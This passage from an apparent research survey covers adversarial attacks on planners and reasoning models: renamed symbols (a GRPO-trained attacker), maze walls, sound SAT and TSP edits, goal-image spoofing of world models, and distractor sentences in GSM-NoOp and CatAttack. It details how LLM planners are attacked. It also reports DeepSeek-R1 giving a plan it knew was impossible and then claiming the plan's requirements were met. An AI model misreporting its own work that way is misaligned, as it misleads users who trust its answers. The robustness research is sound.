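Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 11 more tasks than the best classical planner, Scorpion Maidu, when the names were ordinary, but three fewer when they were random. Results in 2023 were very different. Planning ability alone does not explain which models lost few tasks after renaming. Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 solved almost the same number of tasks with ordinary names, but R1 lost more than three times as many as Gemini when the names changed.

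Small differences in these scores may be due to chance, since each model had only one attempt per task. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved four more tasks in Transport, a delivery domain, with random names than with ordinary ones. Gemini 3 Pro did the same in Blocksworld.

#### Recognising a domain in disguise

A model could also do well on a disguised task by recognising the familiar puzzle behind it. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of this in Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning. Gemini consistently identified four of the eight domains from their structure alone: Blocksworld, Transport, Sokoban (pushing boxes around a grid) and Floortile (robots painting floor tiles). It never identified Childsnack (making sandwiches for children), Miconic (running a lift), Rovers (exploring a planet) or Spanner (collecting tools to tighten nuts). Yet in these four domains it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks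 with random names than with the original ones, so recognition cannot account for most of its success with random names.

Recognition may still have helped in the domains where it happened. The next table divides the domains into the two groups and gives three models' total scores for each group.

| Model | Four domains that Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised | Four domains that it did not |
|---|---|---|
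| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 104 → 97 | 141 → 134 |
| GPT-5 | 73 → 43 | 132 → 109 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 50 → 12 | 107 → 81 |

Gemini lost seven tasks in each group. GPT-5 lost 41% of its solved tasks in the first group and 17% in the second, and R1 lost 76% and 24%. Renaming caused the other two models' larger losses in the domains that Gemini recognised. Gemini may have avoided similar losses there by recognising the puzzle, or it may simply be better at working with unfamiliar symbols. The scores are consistent with both explanations, and the written reasoning cannot settle the matter because a model can benefit from similar problems in its training without mentioning them.

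Gemini 3.1 Pro also used substantially more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536. Some of its robustness therefore came from extra computation, and a tighter limit might have widened the gap.

### Training a model to choose the names

Renaming actions and objects with random strings gives a rough estimate of how a model performs when nobody has chosen the names carefully. Estimating the worst case requires an adversarial search for names that reduce performance further.

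Obadinma and Zhu (2026), in *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners*, trained a language model to do this. Their attacker, Symbolic-Swapper, is a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. It reads a task description and writes a new name for each action, fact and object, leaving the rest of the description unchanged.

They used three tasks that strong models normally solve easily. In Go To Object, an agent on a four-by-four grid has to reach one of two objects and then perform the action "done". In Unlock, it has to pick up a key, walk to a locked door and open it. The third task is Blocks World with up to five blocks. The prompts describe all three mostly in English.

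The training works as follows:

1. Obadinma and Zhu collect 500 vocabularies that made a planner fail at least 60% of the time. Some consist of random English words, and others come from the untrained Llama model. They train the attacker to reproduce these, which also teaches it the required format.
2. The attacker writes four new vocabularies for a task.
3. A program inserts each vocabulary into the same randomly chosen problem. DeepSeek-V3.2, a cheaper stand-in for the main target, tries to solve the four versions, and a checker tests its plans.
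4. Each vocabulary receives a reward, mostly for making the plan fail.
5. After some of the failures, another model, GPT-4.1-mini, reads the planner's reasoning and writes a short note on which names caused trouble. The note goes into a memory, and the attacker sees a randomly chosen note the next time it writes names.
6. GRPO, the training method that SABER also uses, compares the four rewards and updates the attacker.

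If the plan fails, the reward is

R = 2 + 0.5 × mean(1 − *s*) − 0.1*m*

Here *s* is the similarity in meaning between an old name and its replacement, on a scale from 0 to 1, and *m* is the number of duplicate, unchanged or missing names. If the plan is valid, the reward is −0.1*m*. For example, a vocabulary with an average similarity of 0.6 and one duplicate gets a reward of 2.1 if the plan fails and −0.1 if it is valid. The bonus for distant meanings is at most 0.5, so the attacker gains far more from making the planner fail than from choosing unrelated words.

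The reward could encourage the attacker to make problems unsolvable, for example by giving two facts the same name. To prevent this, a program replaces any duplicate with a generic numbered name. A symbolic solver then checks that every renamed problem can be solved before the planners under test receive it, so a failed plan is not the result of an unsolvable problem.

#### Results

Obadinma and Zhu mainly targeted DeepSeek-R1, but they also tested the names on OpenAI's o4-mini, which they had not used in training. They compared the trained attacker's names with random English words and with names from the untrained Llama model, which they had asked for deceptive names. Each score below is the share of 250 problems the planner solved when it wrote its whole plan in one go.

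| Task | Planner | Original names | Random words | Untrained attacker | Trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unlock | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.14 |
| Unlock | o4-mini | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.16 |
| Go To Object | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.29 |
| Go To Object | o4-mini | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Blocks World | DeepSeek-R1 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| Blocks World | o4-mini | 0.92 | 0.44 | 0.72 | 0.40 |

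In Unlock, random words lowered R1's success rate by only 10 percentage points, while the optimised names lowered it by 69. A developer who tested only random words would have judged R1 fairly robust on this task. The optimised names were almost as effective against o4-mini, which solved 16% of the Unlock problems when they were used.

In Blocks World, by contrast, replacing the familiar names with random words caused most of the drop in score for three models that Obadinma and Zhu tested. Random words lowered o4-mini's score to 0.44, and optimised names lowered it by only another four points. Qwen3-Next scored 0.91 with the original names, 0.28 with random words and 0.22 with optimised names, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored 0.93, 0.21 and 0.12.

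The attack's effect also depends on how the planner works. When R1 chose one action at a time and read the resulting state before choosing the next, its score fell only from 1.00 to 0.92 on Go To Object, but from 0.99 to 0.53 on Unlock. Across the three tasks and four ways of running R1, the relative fall ranged from 8% to 97%.

In an ablation, the researchers trained the attacker without some of its parts to see which ones make it effective. They used Unlock with R1 and averaged the results over three training runs.

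| Training | Solved in one go | Solved one action at a time |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO only | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| GRPO and supervised start | 0.18 | 0.78 |
| GRPO and reward for distant meanings | 0.20 | 0.70 |
| GRPO and feedback memory | 0.19 | 0.75 |
| Everything | 0.14 | 0.53 |

When R1 planned in one go, it scored 0.63 with names from the untrained attacker, so GRPO by itself accounts for most of the improvement in that setting. The additions matter more when R1 acts one step at a time. No single addition lowers its score below 0.70, but all three together lower it to 0.53.

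#### What the damaging names look like

The attacker tends to run several words together. One of its Blocks World vocabularies turned "unstack" into "toddlerfrostingfibonacci" and the term for one block being on another into "suddenlyfurnacesundermine". Length does not seem to be the main problem. In Go To Object, the optimised names were longer than random words (14.5 characters on average, against 9.5), but the vocabularies that usually defeated R1 had shorter names than those that usually did not (11.3 characters against 15.8). Judging by the Llama model's probabilities, the optimised descriptions were also no more surprising as text than those with random words.

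Another possible cause is that the new names resemble one another. In that Blocks World vocabulary, two blocks have names beginning with "improvisational", and "furnace" appears in the names of both a block and a fact. Someone reading quickly could easily confuse these names, and perhaps a model could too. Obadinma and Zhu measured how far each new name was from the name it replaced, which does not test this explanation.

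### What goes wrong in the reasoning

Obadinma and Zhu compared R1's reasoning on vocabularies where it failed at least four of five problems with its reasoning on those where it failed at most one. They counted words such as "wait", "actually" and "but", which often signal that a model is correcting itself. They also asked GPT-4.1-mini to pick out reasoning that was vague, incomplete or confused. The table covers the trained attacker's vocabularies.

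| Measure | Go To Object, rarely defeated | Go To Object, usually defeated | Blocks World, rarely defeated | Blocks World, usually defeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-correction words per response | 33.6 | 3.9 | 68.2 | 42.9 |
| Share of responses with poor reasoning | 0% | 80% | 0% | 36% |

In Go To Object, R1 almost stopped correcting itself on the renamed problems it failed. The drop was smaller in Blocks World, where R1 used 42.9 self-correction words, close to the 45.0 it used with the original names. GPT-4.1-mini also found nothing wrong with most of the reasoning behind the Blocks World failures, so R1 could produce a bad plan from reasoning that looked sound. These comparisons do not show that less self-correction caused the failures, since a model may correct itself less because it has already lost track of the problem. GPT-4.1-mini was also reading the strange names, which could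 have made sound reasoning look confused.

In one published example, R1 identified a mistake in its plan but gave the plan anyway. The problem describes a tower of four blocks. Translated back into ordinary names, R1's plan begins by unstacking the third block from the top off the top block, which is impossible because the third block is underneath it. R1 correctly wrote in its reasoning that the action was impossible because a required fact was not true at the start. It then considered whether the objects were what it had assumed, and gave the impossible plan "for the sake of completing the task". In the explanation accompanying its final answer, R1 wrote that the initial facts satisfied the action's requirements.

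#### Translating the names back

A model that can work out what the names mean and can plan with ordinary names should be able to translate the names first and then plan. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) made a related prediction that a model able to combine reasoning steps should do much better on Mystery Blocksworld once the prompt explained what each disguised name stood for.

Obadinma and Zhu had the models produce the translation themselves. They gave each model the renamed task, told it that someone had corrupted the names, and asked for a sensible replacement for each name. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each replacement had the same function as the original name. Each model then tried to solve the problems again using its own translation.

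On Go To Object, o4-mini's translation matched 82% of the original names, and the model's success rate rose from 0.60 to 0.98. R1 also recovered most of the meanings, including for vocabularies on which it had usually failed, and then planned successfully. Obadinma and Zhu conclude that the models have the understanding they need but struggle to interpret the names and plan at the same time.

The Blocks World results are less convincing. R1 matched 53% of the names and o4-mini 49%. Five of the 14 names in this task are letters for blocks, and GPT-4.1-mini accepted any common object as a match for those letters, so the models may have recovered fewer than half of the actions and facts. R1's success rate rose from 0.33 to 0.55 and o4-mini's from 0.40 to 0.64, well below the 0.89 and 0.92 they reached with the original names.

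Much of the improvement could also have a simpler explanation. Translation replaces long, confusing strings with ordinary words, which might help even if the words were wrong. The scores with random English words roughly indicate how much this helps.

| Task and planner | Optimised names | After translation | Random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go To Object, o4-mini | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Blocks World, DeepSeek-R1 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
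| Blocks World, o4-mini | 0.40 | 0.64 | 0.44 |

R1 did no better in Blocks World with its own translation than with words chosen at random. Only o4-mini's Blocks World score clearly suggests that recovering the meaning helped. A fairer test would replace the optimised names with short, distinct words unrelated to the task, and compare the scores with those on a correct translation of the same problems. If models did equally well on both, their difficulty would be in reading the names and telling them apart.

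### Random names and chosen names

Corrêa and colleagues found a model whose performance hardly dropped with new names, while Obadinma and Zhu found several whose performance collapsed. These results do not necessarily conflict, because the studies differ in almost every respect. Corrêa and colleagues used hundreds of large competition tasks in PDDL and replaced the names with random strings. Obadinma and Zhu used small tasks, described mostly in English, with names that a trained attacker had written to cause failure. Only DeepSeek-R1 appears in both studies, and it did badly in both. In the competition set, random strings reduced the number of Blocksworld tasks it solved from 19 to 3.

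Random and optimised names also matter in different situations. Software often contains identifiers that mean nothing to a reader, such as automatically generated function names or the codes that a company's workflow system gives its steps. Obadinma and Zhu list several such cases, including robots that learn their own actions and label them automatically. These names are not chosen to cause errors, so tests with random strings are the better guide to how a planner will handle them. Optimised names matter when an attacker can change the names before the planner reads them, for example by tampering with a tool's specification or with the software that passes it on. The attacker would not need the planner's weights, and the transfer results suggest that they could optimise the names on a different model.

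Gemini 3.1 Pro lost little with random strings, but it could still be vulnerable to optimised names. R1 lost little with random words on Unlock and Go To Object, yet optimised names defeated it on most of the problems. All four planners that Obadinma and Zhu report on date from 2025, and nobody appears to have published a test of optimised names on Gemini 3.1 Pro or later models.

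## Changing the facts, constraints or goal of a planning problem

Closing a road, moving a block or replacing the goal changes the planning problem itself, while renaming does not. The old plan may stop working, the best new plan may be longer, or there may be no plan at all. A lower score could therefore mean that the planner made a mistake or only that its task became harder. Classical planners are a useful control because their answers don't depend on training data.

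### One extra wall in a maze

In *Adversarial Planning*, Vie, Sheatsley and colleagues (2022) attacked classical planners by taking actions away from them. One target was D* Lite, a path-finding program that recalculates its route whenever the map changes. An agent had to cross random 15-by-15-cell mazes without moving diagonally. About a quarter of the cells were walls, and the attacker could turn one open cell into a wall while the agent moved.

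To prepare the attack, the researchers generated 500 random mazes and tried placing a wall in each cell along the agent's route. They recorded the 3-by-3 surroundings of the most harmful wall in each maze. During an attack, they checked the cell the agent was about to enter and blocked it if its surroundings matched a recorded pattern. An attacker who knew the agent's next move made 66.9% of the mazes longer to solve or impossible with one wall, and 82.7% with two. One wall added 2.48 steps on average, where the smallest detour on such a grid is two steps.

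D* Lite replans correctly in these mazes: once the wall appears, it finds the shortest remaining route from the agent's position. The agent takes extra steps partly because the maze had no equally short alternative route, and partly because it may already be in a corridor when the wall appears and have to walk back out. In a maze with two separate shortest routes, a wall can often block one without adding any steps.

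The attacker also gained little from knowing how the planner worked. An attacker who knew neither the agent's next move nor D* Lite's rule for estimating distances still succeeded with one wall in 60.4% of mazes and with two walls in 82.8%. Vie and colleagues suggest, from a preliminary look at other planners, that vulnerability depends more on the problem than on the planning algorithm.

Fast Downward showed the same kind of fragility when actions were deleted before it began to plan. One deletion made every test problem unsolvable in Openstacks, a factory-scheduling domain, and two deletions did the same in a domain based on ground traffic at Munich airport. The attack worked less well where the goal splits into independent parts, such as delivering several pieces of data over a network, because the planner only has to repair one part of the plan.

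One result does point to a weakness in the planner. In the data-network domain, deleting six actions lowered the average plan cost. Deleting actions can't create new valid plans, so it can't reduce the lowest possible cost. Fast Downward was running in a mode that doesn't guarantee an optimal plan, and the deletions led it to better plans that it had missed. When an attack only deletes actions, a lower plan cost therefore shows that the original plan wasn't optimal, but an increase doesn't show that the planner is faulty.

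Exact solvers are also vulnerable to problems that slow them down. In *Hard Instances on Demand*, Fravel, Koutecký and Tsitsei (2026) used an optimiser to design whole new problems that would take such solvers as long as possible. One scheduling problem took the solver CP Optimizer 238.6 seconds, compared with 4.5 seconds for the hardest of 100,000 random problems. CP Optimizer still found the best schedule and proved it optimal. A second solver, CP-SAT, did not prove optimality on that problem, so an attack that only slows a solver down can still leave the user without a guaranteed answer by a deadline.

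### Edits that keep the answer known

A learned solver usually gives no proof that its answer is correct, so a tester has to know the right answer to the edited problem. Running an exact solver on every variant works for small problems but soon becomes too slow, especially when the search for a damaging edit tries thousands of variants. Geisler, Sommer and colleagues (2021) avoided re-solving each variant in *Generalization of Neural Combinatorial Solvers Through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* by allowing only edits whose effect on the answer they could prove. They call a set of such edits sound.

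The maze attack would be a sound test of a learned planner if the attacker could add walls only to cells off a known shortest route. Adding walls creates no new routes, so no route could be shorter than the known one. A planner that then took a longer route, or walked into a wall, would have made a mistake.

Soundness also means that edits don't have to be small. A heavily altered maze is still a maze with a shortest route, unlike a photograph, which may no longer show anything after heavy edits. The size of the edit only measures how far the test is from the original problem.

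#### Satisfiability

A satisfiability problem asks whether any choice of true and false values makes a formula true. The formula consists of clauses, and each clause needs at least one true literal, which is a variable or its negation. Take this formula:

(v₁ or v₂ or not v₃) and (v₁ or v₃)

Making v₁ and v₃ true and v₂ false satisfies both clauses. An attacker who knows this solution can add or delete literals without solving the formula again, as long as each clause keeps at least one literal that the solution makes true. For example, deleting v₁ from the second clause leaves only v₃, which is true, so the solution still works. Deleting v₁ from the first clause would leave only v₂ and "not v₃", which are both false. The formula might still have another solution, but the attacker would have to look for it.

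Formulas without a solution are simpler to edit. Adding a clause, or deleting literals from a clause, makes a formula harder to satisfy, so the answer remains "unsatisfiable".

Geisler and colleagues attacked NeuroSAT, a neural network from 2019 that takes a formula as a graph and predicts whether it has a solution. They used the network's gradients to choose edits that changed up to 5% of the literals or, for some unsatisfiable formulas, added 25% more clauses. Half of the test formulas were satisfiable. The table shows NeuroSAT's accuracy after training on formulas with 10 to 40 variables.

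| Formula size | Original formulas | Random sound edits | Chosen sound edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 40 variables | 89.1% | 86.4% | 50.0% |
| 50 to 100 variables | 81.1% | 78.6% | 39.4% |

NeuroSAT's accuracy fell most on satisfiable formulas, to below 20%. A single gradient step lowered it from 79% to 26%, while one random set of edits lowered it only to 74%. Changing 0.2% of the literals could lower it below 50%. NeuroSAT was more robust on unsatisfiable formulas, perhaps because it predicts "satisfiable" only when it has found a solution. Its errors on satisfiable formulas would then be failures to find one.

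The edits preserve one solution but may remove others, which could make the search harder for any solver, not just NeuroSAT. To check this, Geisler and colleagues ran two classical solvers on 100 formulas. On satisfiable formulas, the average time rose from 0.13 to 0.14 milliseconds for Glucose and from 0.10 to 0.14 for MiniSat, with a wide spread in both cases. On unsatisfiable formulas, the edits made both solvers faster. The difficulty therefore seems to be specific to NeuroSAT, although a general increase in difficulty would be hard to detect on formulas that classical solvers finish in a fraction of a millisecond.

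#### The travelling salesman problem

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Geisler and colleagues edit it by adding a city Z to a map whose best tour they already know. Visiting Z between cities A and B adds a detour of

d(A, B) = distance(A, Z) + distance(Z, B) − distance(A, B)

Let P and Q be neighbours on the old tour. If a detour through Z adds less distance between P and Q than between any other pair of cities, the best new tour is the old one with Z inserted between P and Q.

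In any new tour, Z sits between two cities, R and S. Removing Z and joining R to S leaves a tour of the old cities, which can't be shorter than the old best tour. The new tour is therefore at least as long as the old best plus d(R, S), which is at least the old best plus d(P, Q). Inserting Z between P and Q gives a tour of exactly the old best plus d(P, Q), so no tour is shorter.

For example, the best tour of four cities at the corners of a square with sides of length 1 is the perimeter, with length 4. A fifth city inside the square, 0.1 above the middle of the bottom side, adds 0.02 to the length if visited between the two bottom corners. The next smallest detour, between diagonally opposite corners, adds 0.13. The new best tour therefore has length 4.02, which can be worked out without running a solver.

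Geisler and colleagues attacked a network that judges whether a map has a tour within a given length. They set this length 2% above or below that of the shortest tour and adjusted it after adding five cities. When a short enough tour existed, the attack fooled the network in most cases. They also attacked ConvTSP, a network that proposes the tour itself. Adding five cities to maps of 20 made its tours more than 2% longer than the shortest ones. This is a much milder failure, but a simple rule that repeatedly inserts the farthest city builds tours within 2.3% of the shortest on unedited maps.

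These were small, specialised networks, so we can infer little from their scores about the language models that now rival classical planners. The method is easier to apply to those models, because it requires only a proof about the problem.

#### Later work and a gap

A weaker guarantee allows a wider range of edits. *Adversarial Instance Generation and Robust Training for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier attack, ROCO, that edits a problem only in ways that cannot make its best solution worse. For example, if a road is shortened, the old best tour is still available and is no longer than before. A solver that now returns a longer tour than it did before the edit has therefore missed a shorter one, even if nobody knows the new optimum.

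Liu and colleagues' own attack lacks this guarantee. It targets networks that balance several objectives, such as distance and cost, and uses gradients to move the cities or change the other numbers in the problem. These edits change the best solutions, so the researchers compare the networks with conventional methods run on the same edited problems. The reliability of this comparison depends on how good the conventional methods' solutions are. On some knapsack problems, the networks scored about 3% better than the reference, so the reference can't have been optimal.

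Nobody appears to have published a sound structural attack on learned planners that read a PDDL task as a graph, although suitable edits are easy to find. If all preconditions and goals require facts to be true, as in Blocksworld, adding a fact to the start state keeps every old plan valid, because each later state still contains all the facts it had before. In a delivery problem, the extra fact could be a new road. The best plan can become shorter but not longer, so if a learned planner solved the original task and fails on the new one, the failure is a planner error.

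### Planners that search inside a learned model

All of these tests give the solver a true description of the edited problem. An attacker can also falsify the description without changing the world it describes. *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) does this to language-model planners that control agents in simulated or physical environments. The attack inserts false facts about objects or task progress in the planner's input format, without adding a competing command. A planner can then reason correctly from the false facts and still do what the attacker wants.

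When the planner works from images, the false description can be almost invisible. LeWorldModel is a world model, a network trained to predict how a scene will change after an action. It chooses actions as follows:

1. An encoder turns the current camera image into an embedding of 192 numbers. It does the same with a picture of the goal.
2. The planner proposes 300 sequences of actions.
3. A second network, the predictor, estimates the embedding of the scene that each sequence would lead to.
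4. The planner scores each sequence by the squared distance between the predicted embedding and the goal's embedding:

 C = ‖ẑ − z_goal‖²

5. It generates new sequences that resemble the best ones and repeats the process for 30 rounds. The robot acts on the result, and the planner starts again from a new camera image.

The planner knows the goal only through z_goal, so an attacker who controls that embedding controls what the planner aims for.

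#### A goal image with a few altered pixel values

In *Spoofing the Latent State*, Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026) attacked the goal image in Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. They rendered a false goal with the block shifted by about 17 pixels, twice the permitted error. They then searched for tiny changes to the true goal image that would give it nearly the same embedding as the false one. The main attack could change each of a pixel's colour values, which run from 0 to 255, by at most 4. To a person, the altered image still shows the true goal, so the correct plan stays the same.

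The attack needs the encoder's weights, which are public, but not the predictor or the planner. It takes about half a second per image on one GPU. Bhosikar and colleagues ran it on 300 Push-T episodes and 250 episodes each of three other tasks. The table shows how often the planner reached the true goal.

| Task | True goal, clean image | Random noise, up to 8/255 | Attack, up to 4/255 | False goal, clean image |
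|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 87.0% | 87.7% | 32.3% | 18.3% |
| Two-Room (moving between rooms) | 86.0% | 87.2% | 38.4% | 38.4% |
| Reacher (positioning an arm) | 61.2% | 60.4% | 29.6% | 17.6% |
| Cube (moving a cube) | 70.0% | 70.8% | 53.6% | 55.6% |

The last column shows what happens when the planner receives an unaltered image of the wrong goal. A planner that works correctly will pursue that goal and miss the true one, so the 18.3% success rate in Push-T is roughly what a completely effective attack would produce. The attack lowered success by 54.7 percentage points, about four fifths of the possible 68.7. With changes of up to 8/255, success fell to 21.3%, and the planner was mostly pursuing the wrong goal competently, with the block finishing nearer the false goal than the true one in 65% of episodes.

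The attack hurt performance least on Cube, although it altered the embeddings there just as much. In 73.2% of the Cube episodes, the cube was already close enough to the goal at the start, so the planner had little left to do and was harder to mislead.

Even an accidental change to the goal image can reduce a planner's success, as happened in Reacher. When Bhosikar and colleagues redrew the goal image with their own renderer, without moving the arm, success fell from 56.0% to 27.3%. The renderer had shifted the checked pattern on the floor. This harmless shift changed the encoder's output more than a real arm movement of 23 degrees did. They therefore used real frames for the false Reacher goals, to avoid mistaking the effect of the floor for the effect of their attack.

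LeWorldModel has a built-in alarm that compares each predicted embedding with the embedding of the camera image that follows. The alarm can't detect an altered goal image, because the model never predicts the goal.

#### Locating the fault

If the encoder is at fault, a better predictor shouldn't help. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) proves a version of this for cases where an attacker can make two different states produce the same embedding. The predictor then receives the same input for both states and has to make the same prediction. If an action would have different results in the two states, at least one prediction is wrong, however good the predictor is.

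Rathbun and colleagues tested the idea on LeWorldModel and a similar planner, DINO-WM, by attacking the current camera image. Retraining the predictor on an equal mix of clean and attacked images helped little or not at all, and it made planning worse on clean images. Retraining the encoder to give attacked images the same embeddings as the clean originals restored planning almost completely. They didn't attack goal images, but LeWorldModel uses the same encoder for current and goal images.

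#### Models that predict and act together

Some robot policies use one learned model to predict the future and choose actions, without a separate search. In *BadWAM*, Li, Yang and Wang (2026) attacked three of these world-action models on LIBERO, the household benchmark from the SABER experiments. Their attack alters the camera images by up to about 8/255 each time the robot plans its next movements. It requires only 17 queries to the model per plan and no access to the weights. It lowered one model's success rate from 96.5% to 43.1%.

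The other two models show how much of such a drop can come from noise alone.

| Model | Clean images | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts future and actions jointly | 98.1% | 71.0% | 61.5% |
| Predicts the future first, then actions | 98.4% | 75.2% | 66.1% |

Random noise of the same maximum size accounted for nearly three quarters of each drop, and choosing the changes carefully added only nine or ten percentage points. Most of the loss in these two models therefore needed no targeting, although Li and colleagues conclude that the failures come from targeted attacks and not from arbitrary image corruption. In LeWorldModel, noise of about the same size in the goal image had no measurable effect, so nearly all the damage there came from the choice of pixels.

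## Adding irrelevant sentences to a reasoning problem

Adding an irrelevant sentence doesn't change the original problem, so the solver only has to ignore it. Jia and Liang (2017) tested distracting sentences on questions whose answers were phrases in a paragraph. In a math problem, the model has to calculate the answer, so it can mistakenly use an irrelevant number at any step.

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (2023) introduced GSM-IC, a set of 58,052 school math problems, each with an irrelevant sentence inserted, and distinguished off-topic sentences from in-topic ones. It also varied whether the sentence mentioned a relative of someone in the problem, and whether its number was within a factor of ten of a number already in the problem. If a problem asks how many apples Anna has left, a reader can discard the off-topic sentence "The moon has no air"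 without looking at the question, but has to know what the question asks for to discard the in-topic sentence "Anna's sister bought 9 pears."

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

The best-known test of irrelevant but on-topic sentences comes from Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024). The paper turned 100 questions from GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, into templates with blanks for names and numbers. Filling in each template 50 times gave 5,000 problems. Some models did worse on these than on the original questions. Gemma 2 9B fell from 87.0% to 79.1%, while GPT-4o hardly changed.

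GSM-NoOp, a variant of the GSM-Symbolic math benchmark, adds to each problem a clause that looks relevant but should not affect the calculation. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

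Accuracy fell from 94.9% on GSM-Symbolic to 63.1% on GSM-NoOp for GPT-4o, from 92.7% to 77.4% for o1-preview, and from 80.7% to 18.0% for the small model Phi-3-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data and cannot reason logically.

#### Objections

Some of the added clauses are ambiguous. One question is how much more ten sourdough loaves cost than ten muffins if the buyers plan to give away three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, the difference in price for all the items. Both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. This reading is defensible because the "if" makes the donation a condition of the question. Other failures are harder to excuse. In a problem about what Liam should pay now, which gave current prices and mentioned that prices were 10% lower last year, o1-preview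 calculated the total using last year's prices. Giving the same problems to people would help distinguish failures caused by ambiguous wording from real errors.

Critics also questioned the statistics. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, retested 20 of the open models on the original questions and the GSM-Symbolic variants. After accounting for the dependence between the 50 versions of each question, they found a significant change in only eight models. In four of those eight, the change was no longer significant once they also accounted for the larger numbers in the variants, so some of the apparent reasoning failures may have been arithmetic errors. Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their GSM-Symbolic drops are not significant under another test that earlier critics proposed.

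This criticism weakens the GSM-NoOp results much less, and Długosz and colleagues did not retest them. Even if each template counted as a single question, o1-preview's drop of 15.3 percentage points would be about three times its standard error, and most of the other drops were far larger.

### CatAttack

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote clauses to fit each problem. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would work on any problem, like the universal triggers of 2019 but in ordinary English. Their method, CatAttack, needs no access to a model's weights:

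1. An attacker model, GPT-4o, reads a problem, its correct answer and any failed attempts so far. It adds text before or after the problem, then criticises its own version to check that the problem is unchanged.
2. DeepSeek V3, a cheaper stand-in for the real target, tries to solve the new version.
3. A judge model compares the result with the correct answer. If V3 was right, GPT-4o tries again, up to 20 times.
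4. The researchers give the successful versions to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1.
5. People check R1's failures by hand.

Rajeev and colleagues started with 2,000 problems and dropped 382 that V3 got wrong without any attack. The attack made V3 fail on 574 of the remaining 1,618, or 35%. R1 also failed on 114 of those 574 altered problems, a transfer rate of about 20%. The manual check found that only 60% of the altered problems still meant the same as the originals, and that R1's answer was really wrong in about 80% of those. Roughly half of the 114 apparent failures were therefore genuine.

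The 35% figure also needs a baseline. V3 had solved each of the 1,618 problems once, but a model that gets a problem wrong on 2% of its attempts has a 33% chance of at least one wrong answer in 20. Asking V3 the unaltered questions up to 20 times would show how much the added text contributed.

Some of the wrong answers suggest how the error arose. In one problem, Kim spends $25,000 to open a store, has expenses of $1,500 a month and recovers her money in ten months, so her monthly revenue is $4,000. After the attacker added advice to save at least 20% of your earnings, V3 answered $4,625. That would be correct if Kim set aside 20% of her monthly profit, so V3 seems to have used the advice in its calculation. When a coin-tossing problem was followed by the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, V3's answer changed from 7/128 to 7/32. This looks like an ordinary mistake with a power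 of two and has no apparent connection to the remark.

#### The three sentences and the "300%"

In a further test, Rajeev and colleagues added the savings advice, the fact about cats, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" each to 225 new problems. R1 got 1.5% of the original problems wrong. For 4.5% of the problems, it got at least one of the three altered versions wrong. In the abstract, they call this an increase of more than 300%, though tripling is an increase of 200%.

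On 225 problems, an error rate of 1.5% is about three errors and 4.5% is about ten, so R1 still solved more than 95% of the problems. When a model makes few errors to begin with, a few more can multiply its error rate. The table compares this result with three from GSM-NoOp, whose baselines are the models' GSM-Symbolic scores.

| Model and test | Errors before | Errors after | Ratio | Rise in percentage points |
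|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, CatAttack | 1.5% | 4.5% | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| o1-preview, GSM-NoOp | 7.3% | 22.6% | 3.1 | 15.3 |
| GPT-4o, GSM-NoOp | 5.1% | 36.9% | 7.2 | 31.8 |
| Phi-3-mini, GSM-NoOp | 19.3% | 82.0% | 4.2 | 62.7 |

R1 and o1-preview both made about three times as many errors as before, but o1-preview's error rate rose by five times as many percentage points. The ratio matters when a system depends on a very low error rate, such as one that checks thousands of invoices. The rise in percentage points shows how often the attack changes the outcome. Headline figures may use either measure. Mirzadeh and colleagues report drops of "up to 65%" in percentage points of accuracy, while CatAttack's 300% is a ratio of error rates, so the 65-point drop is a much larger effect.

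Even the tripling overstates the attack's effect, because three versions of a problem give R1 three chances to get it wrong. If R1 made independent errors on 1.5% of its attempts, at least one of three attempts would be wrong 4.4% of the time, even without the added sentences. Real errors tend to cluster on the hardest problems, so the actual rate would be lower, but still above 1.5%. The results for single sentences don't have this problem. The sentence suggesting 175 as the answer doubled R1's error rate, the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7, and the cat sentence left it unchanged. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller model trained on R1's outputs, the cat sentence multiplied errors by 1.24. Neither model's result for the cat sentence supports the abstract's claim that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong answer.

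The most effective sentence for R1, "Could the answer possibly be around 175?", is also the least irrelevant, because it gives a false hint about the answer. It might well mislead a student too.

Weights & Biases' *Cats confuse reasoning LLM's?*, which describes the version presented at a 2025 conference, reports a larger test on 1,000 GSM8K problems in which error rates rose by up to 700%. It does not give the starting error rates, so the number of additional mistakes is unclear.

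#### Longer answers

The added sentences also made many answers longer. The table shows how often an answer exceeded a given multiple of its original length.

| Model | Over 1.5 times | Over 2 times | Over 4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
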